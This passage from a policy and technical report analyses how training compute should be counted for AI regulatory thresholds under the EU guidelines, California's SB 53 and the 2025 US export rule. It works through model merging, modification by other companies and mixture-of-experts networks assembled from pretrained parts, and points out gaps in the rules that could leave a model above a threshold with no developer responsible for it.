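The number of parameters cancels out, so the comparison depends only on the number of training tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3 model was pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so a company would need to train it on more than 5.2 trillion new tokens to exceed one-third of the pre-training compute. Few modifications are close to that size, and the Commission acknowledges that the criterion is mainly for the future.

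A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses one-third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3e24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and about 3.3e22 if it doesn't. This can make the test much stricter for companies that build on a model whose provider keeps its training compute secret. Suppose the original model took 6e24 FLOP to train and doesn't have systemic risk. A company that knows the figure can use 2e24 FLOP before it meets the criterion, while one that can't find out meets it at about one-sixtieth of that amount.

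The new provider's duties also depend on whether the original model has systemic risk. If it doesn't, the new provider mostly has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. If it does, the guidelines presume that the modified model does too, and the new provider has to notify the Commission and take on the full set of systemic-risk duties.

There is a gap between these two cases. Suppose one company trains a model with 9e24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold of 1e25, and a second company modifies it using another 2e24. The total is 1.1e25, but the modification used only 22% of the original compute, so the second company doesn't meet the one-third criterion for becoming a provider. The first company would have had to notify the Commission if it had done the extra training itself, but the model it trained was below the threshold. The compute figures alone would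 therefore not make either company responsible. The Commission can still intervene, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the Commission has the power to designate models below the systemic-risk threshold.

It can also be hard to tell who made a modification. Many companies fine-tune a model through an online service without receiving its weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

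### What changed after the April 2025 draft

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, published an earlier version of the rules in April 2025 in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. Several rules affecting multi-part models changed before July.

| Subject | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of combining or reusing models | Mixture-of-experts, parameter initialisation | Weight merging, weight averaging, weight initialisation |
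| Earlier compute to include | Training of "the original models" | Training of "the combined model weights" |
| Further training by the same provider | Can create a distinct model above about 3e21 FLOP, or 3e24 for systemic-risk duties | Always part of the same model |
| Modification by another company | About 3e21 FLOP, or 3e24 if the original has systemic risk | One-third of the original's training compute |
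| Accuracy | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% are acceptable | Overall margin of 30% |

The draft described mixture-of-experts as a way of combining "a number of smaller models", which fits only some of these networks. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts network, the developer trains the gate and the sub-networks together from the start. That training run already includes all the relevant compute, so no special rule is needed. A developer can also build such a network from models that it has already trained. The final guidelines no longer name the technique, but their rule on integrating existing weights still covers networks built this way. The Commission gives no reason for removing the example.

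The change from "models" to "weights" could matter when a developer reuses only part of a model, such as the image encoder from a larger network. Under the draft, the developer would count the compute used to train the whole original model. The final wording suggests counting only the compute used to train the weights the developer kept. But if the encoder was trained together with the rest of the network, there may be no clear way to divide the compute between them, and counting the whole run would be the cautious choice.

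The draft also had a rule for the gap described above. If the original model was trained with less than 1e25 FLOP, and the modifier knew or could reasonably find out the amount, the AI Office would have added it to the modifier's own compute. If the total exceeded 1e25 FLOP, the modifier would have been responsible for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission left this rule out of its final section on modifiers. A company that passes the one-third mark might still have to add the original compute under the rule on reused weights, but a company below that mark would not normally be a provider.

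### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law when the governor approved it on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). It has no equivalent of the Commission's annex, so a developer has to work from the statute's definitions.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines three terms that build on one another. An "artificial intelligence model" is an "engineered or machine-based system" that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs. A "foundation model" is an artificial intelligence model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 1e26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations count, a developer can't lower its total by switching to an integer format.

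Under the statute, that total includes "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. This clearly covers a model that one company trains in stages. For the assistant, the developer would add pre-training, reinforcement learning and the joint stage, which gives 8.5e24 FLOP. It is less clear whether the developer should add the image encoder's 5e23, because training the encoder was neither the language model's original run nor a modification of it. The assistant is far below the California threshold either way, but for a product more than ten times as large, counting the encoder could determine whether the total crosses the threshold.

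The definitions don't mention distillation, synthetic data, merged weights or products that use several models. The statute refers to one original run and one preceding model, but a merged model may have two of each. The statute's list begins with "shall include", which allows other kinds of compute to count but doesn't identify any. A developer could reasonably leave out the compute used to train a teacher model, since the statute doesn't list it. The developer would have less reason to leave out one of two merged parents, because training that parent produced weights that are now part of the released model.

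The word "system" in the first definition is also ambiguous. On its own, it could cover a whole chatbot, including its filter, so the compute of several networks would count toward one threshold. But other parts of the statute refer to combining a frontier model "with other software" and define a model weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that training adjusts. These passages make more sense if the model is one part of a product, so a narrower reading seems better, though the statute doesn't settle the point.

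California's statute leaves unclear who is responsible when one company builds on another's model. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9e25 operations and a second adds 2e25 of reinforcement learning. The result appears to be a frontier model, because the total is 1.1e26 and the statute doesn't require one company to have done all the training. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The second company could argue that it isn't a frontier developer because it used only 2e25 operations itself, and the words "the person has used" support that argument. A regulator could reply that the threshold expressly includes the original run, whoever paid for it. If the company is right, a model could be above the threshold with no developer responsible for it, much like the gap in the EU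 guidelines.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update these definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. A short list of countable training stages would meet these criteria better than a rule that requires a judgement about what improved the model. The department can only make recommendations, and the legislature would decide whether to change the statute.

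New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate developers of frontier models. Each law has its own definitions, so a count prepared for California may not satisfy them.

### The 2025 export rule

The most detailed American counting rule, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), is no longer in use. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Under a category called ECCN 4E091, it controlled exports of the unpublished weights of models trained with 1e26 or more operations. It is still a useful example of how a regulator might deal with models that help to train other models.

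"Operations" included pre-training and all later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and curating data. The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrated the count with a single-layer network and arrived at the same 6ND formula that developers use.

If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished synthetic data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a company trained a model with 6e25 operations, 15% of them on unpublished texts from a closed model. Training the closed model took 5e25 operations, and generating the texts took 1e24. The company would have reported 1.11e26 operations, enough to bring the new model under the controls. With a 9% share, it would have reported 6e25. This difference would have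 given developers a strong reason to stay just below 10%. If several closed models together generated the data used for more than 10% of the training operations, the developer had to add the training operations of only the one that took the most to train.

The rule also prevented double counting. If model A helped train models B and C, which both helped train model D, the developer would count A's training only once. Neither the Commission's annex nor SB 53 contains such an instruction, although the same problem can arise whenever several parts of a product come from one earlier model.

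For closed models derived from open ones, the Bureau of Industry and Security counted only the additional training. The controls applied only if that training exceeded 2.5e25 operations or 25% of a reference amount, whichever was higher. The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2e25, and the wording doesn't make clear which model's operations the percentage refers to. If it refers to the original model's training, the percentage sets the limit whenever the original used more than 1e26 operations. Under that reading, a company could have added up to 5e25 operations to an open model trained with 2e26 without the controls applying.

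This test was more lenient toward people who adapted small models than the EU's one-third criterion is. A company that started from an open model trained with 3e24 operations could have added more than eight times that amount before reaching the American limit, but it would meet the EU's criterion for becoming a provider after adding just over 1e24. The Commission is trying to identify who is responsible for a changed model, whereas the export rule was meant to limit who could obtain the most powerful closed models without restricting ordinary work on open ones.

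## Merging the weights of separately trained models

Merging arithmetically combines the weights of several trained models into one new set of weights. The result is a single network that needs no more memory or time to run than one of the original models. The rules in the previous sections can give very different training compute totals for such a network.

Averaging model weights takes very little compute. A weighted average of k models with N parameters each takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter per model, or 2kN operations. Training one of these models on a single token takes about 6N operations, so averaging six models takes about as many operations as training one of them on two tokens. The compute total for a merged model therefore depends almost entirely on how much of the parent models' training the developer includes.

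### How merging works

The simplest kind of merging uses a single training run. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, and can average the last k of them:

θ = (1/k) × (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ)

Each training step follows a gradient computed from a small random batch of data, so the weights jitter around a good solution instead of settling on it. Averaging checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, cancels some of the jitter. Developers usually get the same effect by lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, towards the end of a run. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two methods by training two copies of a model from the same starting point for 250 billion more tokens each, one at a constant learning rate and the other at a falling one. Averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate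 run matched the model trained with the falling rate.

Large developers now rely on merging. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open language models. The team pre-trained five of them at a constant learning rate and then averaged the final checkpoints. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a run of 25 trillion tokens, and the base model that the developers chose for further training was also a merge of checkpoints. The thesis *Model Merging* (2026) points out that some long-established optimisation methods, such as keeping a moving average of the weights during training, are merges too.

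Developers also merge models that they trained separately for different skills. They start from a shared base model, make several copies, and train one on programming, another on mathematics and so on. They then take a weighted average of these specialists:

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₖθₖ, where the α's add up to 1

A related method works with the changes that each specialist made to the base model's weights, θ₀. The developer subtracts the base from each specialist and adds the differences back with chosen coefficients:

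θ = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + … + λₖ(θₖ − θ₀)

If the λ's add up to 1, the base cancels out and the formula becomes the weighted average above. If they add up to more than 1, the merged model can be further from the base than any weighted average.

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.56, 0.50 and 0.47 in three specialists. The plain average is 0.51. Adding each specialist's full difference from the base gives 0.50 + 0.06 + 0 − 0.03 = 0.53. For many of its model's weights, the K2 Team used a third method that averages only the nonzero differences, which gives 0.50 + (0.06 − 0.03)/2 = 0.515. With this method, a specialist whose weight didn't change doesn't dilute the others' changes.

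The choice of coefficients can substantially affect the merged model's performance. In *Accordion* (2026), halving the mathematics and programming weight differences in the layers that process every token improved the merged model's mathematics results by about 4 percentage points, compared with adding all differences in full.

### Why the parents have to be related

All these formulas combine weights in the same position in each network, so the parents need matching architectures. A 40-layer model has no weights to combine with the last 20 layers of a 60-layer model.

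Two networks need more than matching shapes to merge well, because weights in the same position can have different functions in each network. Suppose a network has two internal units. Each unit multiplies the input by one weight and then by another, and the network adds the two results. In network P, the first unit has weights 2 and 3 and the second has zeros. In network Q, the units are swapped. Both networks multiply their input by 6. Averaging them gives each unit weights of 1 and 1.5, so the merged network multiplies its input by 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 instead of 6.

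Now suppose both parents start as copies of P. Further training changes the first unit's weights to 2.2 and 3 in one copy and to 2 and 3.2 in the other, so the copies output 6.6 and 6.4. Averaging their weights gives 2.1 and 3.1, and the merged model outputs 6.51, which is between the parents' outputs. Merging works here because the unit kept its role in both copies and the changes were small.

The K2 Team checked this in their largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. They compared the main directions along which each weight matrix acts, before and after specialist training. The median direction had turned by only 1.6 to 3.8 degrees, depending on the specialist.

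Cohere, a Canadian AI company, also found that the parents had to remain compatible. According to *Command A* (2025), its report on the language model of that name, Cohere started all its specialists from one model that already followed instructions and mixed a little data from other fields into each specialist's training. Small differences in style or formatting between specialists could damage the merge, and Cohere concluded that keeping the specialists consistent with each other mattered more than making each one as good as possible.

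A weighted average doesn't strictly require a shared base, because its formula doesn't include θ₀. But two large models pre-trained from different random starting points are likely to resemble P and Q, and in practice nearly all merges combine closely related models. This matters for counting because related models have training in common.

### How developers use merging

Cohere merged model weights at two points while developing Command A, which has 111 billion parameters. It first trained six specialist models on example answers and averaged their weights. It then trained six more specialists from the merged model, using preferences and rewards, and averaged those too. Finally, it trained the result further in a "polishing" phase, which brought the model closer to human preferences. Cohere chose how much each specialist counted in the averages by trial and error, and found that more complicated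 merging methods gave no significant improvement.

The merged model scored on average 1.8% lower than the specialists in their own fields, with the largest drop in programming. A small number of further training steps, at a learning rate 10 to 20 times lower than before, raised many scores to or above the specialists' level.

The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialists for their largest model, then merged them in a few minutes. They tested the merged model before training it further, so the scores measure the effect of merging alone.

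| Test | Before specialist training | Specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| τ³-Banking (using software tools) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| GDPval (office work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| HLE (expert-level questions) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 37.8 | none | 46.1 |

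The merged model beat the relevant specialist on three of these tests and nearly matched it on a fourth. On the banking test, it kept about two-thirds of the specialist's gain. It also improved on command-line tasks, although none of the specialists was trained for them.

The team then fine-tuned the merged model on 330 billion tokens to fix the remaining weaknesses. That took about 4.7e22 FLOP, using the 6ND formula with 23.6 billion active parameters. The training before the specialists split off covered about 17 trillion tokens and took about 2.4e24 FLOP, some fifty times as much. Both figures are slightly low because they leave out the extra attention computation for long texts. The model is well below 1e25 FLOP even with that included, but it shows that training after a merge can be a very small part of the total.

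Some developers continue training after a merge. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes merging several specialists, lightly fine-tuning the result and then training it to imitate more than ten other models. Others deploy the merged model without further training. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Russian company T-Tech fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model, once and then trained three specialists from that shared checkpoint. T-Tech merged the specialists into the model it deployed, which handles 116 million requests a month.

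### Counting a merged model

Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 6e24 FLOP, then trains three copies of it as specialists with another 2e24 FLOP each. Each specialist has a total of 8e24 FLOP, below the EU's 1e25 threshold. The developer then merges the three specialists and might train the merged model with a further 5e23 FLOP.

| Counting method | Merge only | With further training |
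|---|---|---|
| Every training stage once | 1.2e25 | 1.25e25 |
| Full total of every parent | 2.4e25 | 2.45e25 |
| Largest parent only | 8e24 | 8.5e24 |
| Joint-training rule, read literally | no combined figure; 8e24 for each specialist | 1.25e25 |
| Project-wide count | at least 1.2e25 | at least 1.25e25 |

Counting every stage once gives 6e24 + 3 × 2e24 = 1.2e25 for the base and the three specialised stages. Erben and colleagues explicitly recommend this. Paragraph 121 of the Commission's guidelines, the rule on reused weights, has no instruction about shared bases, but the developer trained the base only once, so 1.2e25 is the natural reading. SB 53 probably gives the same figure, because the three specialised stages are all later modifications of one original run. The total is far below California's threshold of 1e26.

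Adding the full total of every parent counts the base three times. In general, with a base of C₀ and k specialists that each add c, counting every stage once gives C₀ + kc, while adding full totals gives kC₀ + kc. The second figure is hard to defend when the specialists use little compute compared with the base. If the developer trained ten specialists with 1e22 FLOP each, it would have used 6.1e24 FLOP but would report 6e25. The error also multiplies with every round of merging. Command A had two rounds with six specialists each, so adding full totals throughout would count its pre-training 36 times.

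Merged models share the most training compute when they are checkpoints from a single run. If a developer averages checkpoints saved after 5.8e24, 5.9e24 and 6e24 FLOP, adding their totals would give 1.77e25 FLOP, although the whole run took only 6e24. The sum is too high because each checkpoint's total includes all the training before it. Erben and colleagues would count the first checkpoint's compute plus only what each later checkpoint added, which gives 6e24 FLOP.

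Shared training also changes the result for the two-parent merge in the opening example, whose parents took 6e24 FLOP each. The total of 1.21e25 is right only if the parents had no training in common. If 5.5e24 of each parent's total came from the same base, the developer would have used 5.5e24 for the base, 5e23 for each parent's separate training and 1e23 for the last stage, for a total of 6.6e24, which is below the threshold.

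Counting only the largest parent would instead understate the compute. Erben and colleagues suggest this method for networks that start from several existing models, but not for merges, and they acknowledge that developers could use it to hide compute. Merging would make that easy. Suppose a developer wants to add 6e24 FLOP of specialised training to the 6e24 FLOP base. If it trained in one sequence, it would report 1.2e25 FLOP. If it split the same work equally among three parallel branches and merged them, it would report only 8e24. Counting every stage once gives 1.2e25 in both cases.

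There is also a mathematical reason to treat parallel branches like ordinary training. Suppose k copies of a model each take one step of size η along their own gradients g₁ to gₖ. The average of the results is:

(1/k) × [(θ₀ − ηg₁) + … + (θ₀ − ηgₖ)] = θ₀ − η × (average of the gradients)

If copies of a model each take one step of plain gradient descent on equal shares of the data, averaging their weights gives exactly the result of one step on all the data. Large training runs split their batches across thousands of chips in much the same way, and the compute of every chip counts. Branches that train for thousands of steps before merging are no longer equivalent to a single run, but it would be odd to stop counting their compute after some number of steps.

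### Merging without further training

The Frontier Model Forum's joint-training rule doesn't cover models merged without further training. It covers combined models that a developer trains further and systems whose models never trained together. Such a merged model has one set of weights, so it doesn't draw on several models when it runs, but no training step updated those weights as a whole.

Under a literal reading of the rule, the developer in the example would report 8e24 FLOP for each specialist and nothing for the merged model, which may be the only one it releases. If it added the 5e23 FLOP of training, it would report 1.25e25 FLOP for the merged model, because that last stage, only 4% of the total, would bring the other 96% into one figure.

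A developer just above the threshold therefore has a reason to leave out the last stage, and may lose little performance by doing so. Cohere's merged model was already within 2% of its specialists on average, and the K2 Team's merged model did better than several of its specialists. T-Tech's deployed model shows that a company can build a useful product without the last stage. In T-Tech's own comparison on its users' requests, the model scored 69.6, against 65.8 for an open model with about seven times as many parameters. Nothing suggests that T-Tech stopped at the merge to avoid reporting compute.

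The Forum's reason for excluding discarded branches, that they are not part of the final model, suggests a way to close the gap. Merged specialists are part of the final model because their weights went into the average. They also share a base that was trained as a single network, so they are not unrelated models bundled into one product. On this reading, the merged model counts as one model with 1.2e25 FLOP, whether or not more training follows. The Forum could make this explicit by adding that a single set of merged weights is always one model.

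The Commission and Erben and colleagues reach that result directly, because neither requires training after the merge.

It is harder to decide who is responsible when someone merges other companies' models. Suppose three companies publish specialists built on the same open base, and a fourth company merges them. The merged model has a cumulative total of 1.2e25 FLOP, but the fourth company has done almost no computation. The EU's one-third criterion for modifiers could give two very different answers:

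- If the modification is only the arithmetic, its compute is negligible and the fourth company doesn't meet the criterion.
- If one specialist is the original model and the modification includes the training behind the other two, that training comes to 4e24 FLOP. This is half of the original's 8e24, so the company does meet the criterion.

The guidelines don't specify which calculation applies. The second calculation is more consistent with paragraph 121, but under it, someone who merged three downloaded files on an ordinary computer could have the duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk. The first calculation could leave no one responsible for the merged model. The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could decide such cases based on what the merged model can do. It would probably have to, because a merge can change capabilities substantially while using negligible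 compute.

### Merged and discarded branches

Both the Forum and Erben and colleagues leave discarded branches out of the compute total, but merging makes it harder to tell which branches a developer has discarded.

*If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (Khalifa, Tan and colleagues, 2024) studied 16 checkpoints from separate training runs in the development of a model with 104 billion parameters. Some were better at programming, others at following instructions, and developers would normally have discarded most of them. The researchers searched for the weighted average of the checkpoints with the best combined score on two or three tests at a time. The best merges scored roughly two to four points higher than the best single checkpoint.

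Almost all the checkpoints contributed. In the three-test experiment, each of the five best merges included at least 9 of the 16 with nonzero weight, and in two of the two-test experiments the best merge used nearly all of them. One checkpoint, trained only on code, scored zero on a reasoning test because it answered every question with code. It still had a weight of 0.09 in the best merge for programming and reasoning, which is more than an equal share.

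A branch that ends up in a merge has contributed to the final weights, so its training should count even if the branch performed poorly on its own. Suppose the developer in the worked example had also trained a disappointing fourth specialist with 2e24 FLOP. The total would remain 1.2e25 FLOP if the developer deleted that specialist, but would rise to 1.4e25 if the merge included it, even with a weight of 0.02.

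Counting the full compute of every branch with a nonzero coefficient is crude but easy to check. An auditor with the parents' weights and the merging settings could repeat the merge, using far less compute than a large training run, and compare the result with the released model. The rule may seem excessive when it counts 2e24 FLOP in full for a branch with a coefficient of 0.02. A developer could instead multiply each branch's compute by its coefficient, but the size of the coefficient is not a reliable measure of the branch's contribution. It also depends on the merging formula, since coefficients for differences in weights don't have to add up to 1. A checkpoint's own scores don't solve the problem, because Khalifa and colleagues found that they did not predict how useful it would be in a merge.

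The same test works for branches that developers try in a merge and then drop. Cohere made trial merges that each left out one specialist, to see whether any specialist was harming the others. If a developer drops a specialist from the final merge for this reason, that specialist is a discarded branch whose training only helped the developer make a decision.

Testing candidate merges also takes computation. Cohere found that merging was cheap but evaluating each candidate was expensive. Khalifa and colleagues tried 50 sets of weights in each search and estimated that this took about 10% as much compute as one round of fine-tuning and preference training. (Their absolute figures are far too low, because they used the number of texts where the formula needs the number of tokens. The same shortcut affects both sides of the comparison, so the ratio may still be roughly right.)

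Using test scores to search for the final model's weights goes beyond the purely diagnostic testing that the European Commission exempts, so the compute used in the search would seem to count under the Commission's general rule. Erben and colleagues' second question also suggests counting it, because the scores depend on these particular models and would be of little use for merging others. For large models, the amount of compute used in the search is probably too small to matter.

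### Does merging add compute faster than capability?

Erben and colleagues raise an objection to their own recommendation. They argue that when a developer merges two independently trained models, the compute adds up but the capabilities don't grow in proportion. They worry that counting all the compute could discourage a useful technique, and cite Khalifa and colleagues as evidence.

That experiment supports the objection only in part. Merging gave modest gains over the best single checkpoint, but the experiment didn't measure how capability changed with the parents' total training compute. Its 16 checkpoints came from fine-tuning and preference training, which usually take little compute compared with pre-training, so it offers no direct evidence about merging two models that each had a large pre-training run.

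Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, give a much better test. They trained specialists in nine fields from base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, produced 10,866 merged models and measured how well each predicted text from the nine fields. The average loss followed a simple formula, where N is the size of the model and k is the number of specialists:

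loss = L(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

L(N) is a floor that depends on the model's size, A(N) sets how far above the floor a merge begins, and b is a small correction. Adding specialists shrinks the second term but never lowers the floor. The term shrinks because each specialist's changes include some that help in general and some that are specific to its field, and averaging k specialists divides the variance of the field-specific part by k.

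Applied to the worked example, with b set to zero, the formula gives the following picture.

| Specialists merged | Compute, every stage once | Distance above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8e24 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.2e25 | 33% |
| 6 | 1.8e25 | 17% |
| 9 | 2.4e25 | 11% |

Going from one specialist to three adds 4e24 FLOP and removes two-thirds of the distance. Going from six to nine adds 6e24 FLOP and removes only another 6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the first five or six specialists. The table is only illustrative, because they fine-tuned their specialists on fairly small datasets and the formula describes an average over many possible combinations. But the pattern supports the objection that a developer can keep adding specialists, and therefore compute, with almost no further effect on the model.

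Like merging, pre-training has diminishing returns, but regulators still count all the compute it uses. It is fairer to compare merging with what the developer could have achieved by using the same compute differently.

T-Tech compared merging three specialist models with training one model on all three goals together. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, training for two of the goals together raised the instruction-following score from 0.731 to 0.801 but lowered the score for calling software functions from 61.2 to 54.5. Adding the third goal restored the function-calling score but reduced the instruction-following score to 0.687, below its starting value. Only one joint configuration was competitive, and it needed 1.7 times the training budget. In this case, merging produced more capability per operation than joint training did.

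*Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) reports that leading developers often train specialists and then consolidate them, but that plain merging often gives worse results than other methods of consolidation. Wang and colleagues found that merging performed nearly as well as fine-tuning one model on all fields together, while using negligible chip time. The chip-time comparison appears to leave out the specialists' training, so it can't show that merging needs less compute overall.

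The objection is therefore a good reason to count a shared base only once, since counting it repeatedly would inflate a total that already tends to overstate capability. It is a weaker reason to leave out the specialists' own training. Including that training hardly changes the total if it used little compute, and leaving it out when it used a lot would let a developer move a large part of its training into parallel branches and stop reporting it. If a merge of many specialists passes 1e25 FLOP without becoming especially capable, its provider can still contest the classification.

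## Building one network from pretrained parts

A developer can build a larger network from trained parts, keeping each part's weights intact instead of blending them into one set, as in merging. The parts of a mixture-of-experts network may come from language models trained on different subjects, while an assistant that reads pictures typically combines a language model with an image encoder. The result is a single network, but its parts may have had very little training together.

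### A mixture-of-experts trained from scratch

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention block, followed by a feed-forward block that processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts replaces the single feed-forward block with several parallel ones, called experts. A small gate scores the experts for each token x, and the layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores:

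output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x)

Here E₁(x) to Eₖ(x) are the outputs of the selected experts, and g₁ to gₖ are the weights that the gate gives them.

In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the gate, the experts and the shared layers train together from the start. The network is therefore one model under the joint-training rule, and there is no compute from earlier training to add.

N in the 6ND formula is again the number of active parameters. Suppose a network has 3 billion parameters in its shared layers and eight experts with 4.25 billion each, counted across all layers. If the gate selects four experts per token, 3 + 4 × 4.25 = 20 billion parameters are active, out of 37 billion. Training this network from scratch on 1.35 trillion tokens would take about 1.6e23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues note that hardware records need no such adjustment, because idle experts don't use the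 chips.

### Experts trained separately

A network with the same architecture can instead be assembled from separately trained models. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) started from Llama-2 7B, an open language model from Meta, and trained three copies separately on mathematics (201 billion tokens), code (210 billion) and Wikipedia (42 billion). They then used the feed-forward blocks of the three specialists and the original model as four experts, averaged the remaining weights and added a new gate. Finally, they trained the whole network on another 80 billion tokens drawn from all the sources.

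*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid that last stage, because it requires someone to have access to all the data at once. The method is for organisations that cannot share their data, such as hospitals and banks. Each data owner starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, and builds a small network with two experts copied from it. The owner freezes one expert and the attention layers, then trains the other expert on 50 billion tokens of its own data. The owner also trains a gate vector, a list of numbers that the network uses to score how well a token suits that expert.

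To join the experts, a developer puts them side by side and stacks their gate vectors. Experts from different owners were never trained together, but each was trained to work with the same public model. The developer can also tune the gate vectors on 5 billion tokens of public data, leaving everything else unchanged.

The final FlexOlmo network has eight experts and about the same dimensions as the invented network above. Its training took much less compute than the 1.6e23 FLOP calculated there, because most of it happened while the model had only 7 billion parameters. A developer should therefore apply the formula to each stage separately, using the parameters that were active at the time. (The figure for FlexOlmo's experts below allows for their frozen weights.)

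| Stage | Branch-Train-MiX | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 8.0e22 | 4.2e22 |
| Separate training of the experts | 1.8e22 | 1.9e22 |
| Training after joining | 5.3e21 | none, or 4e20 for the gate |
| Total, every stage once | 1.04e23 | 6.1e22 |

### How much joint training the experts need

The last stage of Branch-Train-MiX used about 5% of the network's total compute, or 23% of the compute used after the copies separated. One loss trained the whole network, so it counts as one model with 1.04e23 FLOP under the joint-training rule. The parameter-update test gives the same total, because all the earlier training produced weights in the final network.

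However, training the experts during this stage made little difference to the average score. In a shorter experiment with 10 billion tokens of joint training, Sukhbaatar and colleagues froze the experts and trained only the gate and the averaged layers. The average score was 34.7, compared with 34.6 when they trained the experts as well. They concluded that the experts were already trained well enough in their subjects, and that the joint stage mainly adjusted the parts connecting them.

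FlexOlmo's public model scored 42.4 on average across a broad set of tests. The joined network scored 51.3 with no joint training and 52.4 after gate tuning, so nine-tenths of the improvement required no joint training. Training the experts beside the frozen public model mattered much more than gate tuning. Without it, the average score of a smaller version with four experts fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

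Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, adapted the idea to the later stages of training. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Freezing all the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, worked badly for these stages, so they gradually unfroze them and averaged the resulting versions. After joining the experts, they trained only the gate, using 5% of their instruction data. The network scored 49.1, between the 47.8 and 50.5 of two models that they retrained on all the subjects together. (Averaging the weights of whole specialist models gave only 6.5 when those specialists had been through the same extra pre-training, because they had diverged too far.)

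These experiments show a weakness in the joint-training rule. Read literally, the rule means FlexOlmo has no combined compute figure until someone tunes the gate. Tuning changes only 4,096 numbers per expert in each of 32 layers, or about 0.003% of an expert's weights, and adds about one point to the score. That seems too small a change to determine whether 6.1e22 FLOP is counted toward one model.

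A better test would be whether any part of the network was trained to work with another part's internal outputs. FlexOlmo meets this test even before gate tuning, because every expert was trained to work alongside the public model. The network built by Morrison and colleagues also meets it, even though its experts stayed frozen during the final stage. The test also distinguishes these networks from collections of models, because their parts exchange internal numbers that would be of little use to an outside program.

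### Removing and replacing experts

Compute is harder to count when experts stay separate inside the network than when their weights are merged, because separate experts can be removed. An operator can remove a FlexOlmo expert without further training, for example after losing permission to use the data it was trained on. Shi and colleagues removed the news expert and found that news writing got worse while most other abilities barely changed. A removed expert's training no longer contributes to the network in use, so that version's total should exclude its compute. If a developer offers several versions, the one with all the experts has the highest total and is the natural one to compare with a threshold.

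Replacing an expert can also lower a model's total training compute. Morrison and colleagues trained two versions of their code expert to show that a developer could swap in a better one and retrain only the gate. The total counts only training that is still in the network, so it excludes the old expert, much like a discarded branch. If the replacement took less compute to train, the improved model would have a lower total than its predecessor, which is counterintuitive for a quantity called "cumulative".

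Responsibility can be unclear when different organisations train the experts. Each FlexOlmo expert took about 6% as much compute as the public model, and all seven together took about 45%. At a larger scale, no single data owner would meet the EU's one-third criterion for becoming a new provider, but the organisation that joined the experts might, depending on whether the experts' training counts as part of its modification. The same uncertainty arises when one company merges specialists from several others.

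### Ten models with 1e25 FLOP each

Erben and colleagues consider a developer that trains ten models with 1e25 FLOP each and combines them into a mixture-of-experts. They recommend that the developer report only the compute of the largest constituent model, 1e25 FLOP, rather than the combined 1e26 FLOP. They acknowledge that combining models this way directly affects the final parameters, which would normally mean counting all the compute.

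Their main reason is a comparison with ensembles, which choose between separate models or combine the models' answers. They argue that an ensemble mostly uses abilities its members already have, and they expect the same of networks built from existing models. They also consider the maximum more practical. They had seen no evidence that such networks save compute or that developers would commonly use them to avoid thresholds.

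Erben and colleagues admit that their rule could let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. For example, a developer who combined one model trained with 9.9e24 FLOP and nine trained with 9e24 FLOP each would report only 9.9e24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, although the total would be 9.1e25. If developers began to exploit this, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators consider adding up the compute of all the constituents.

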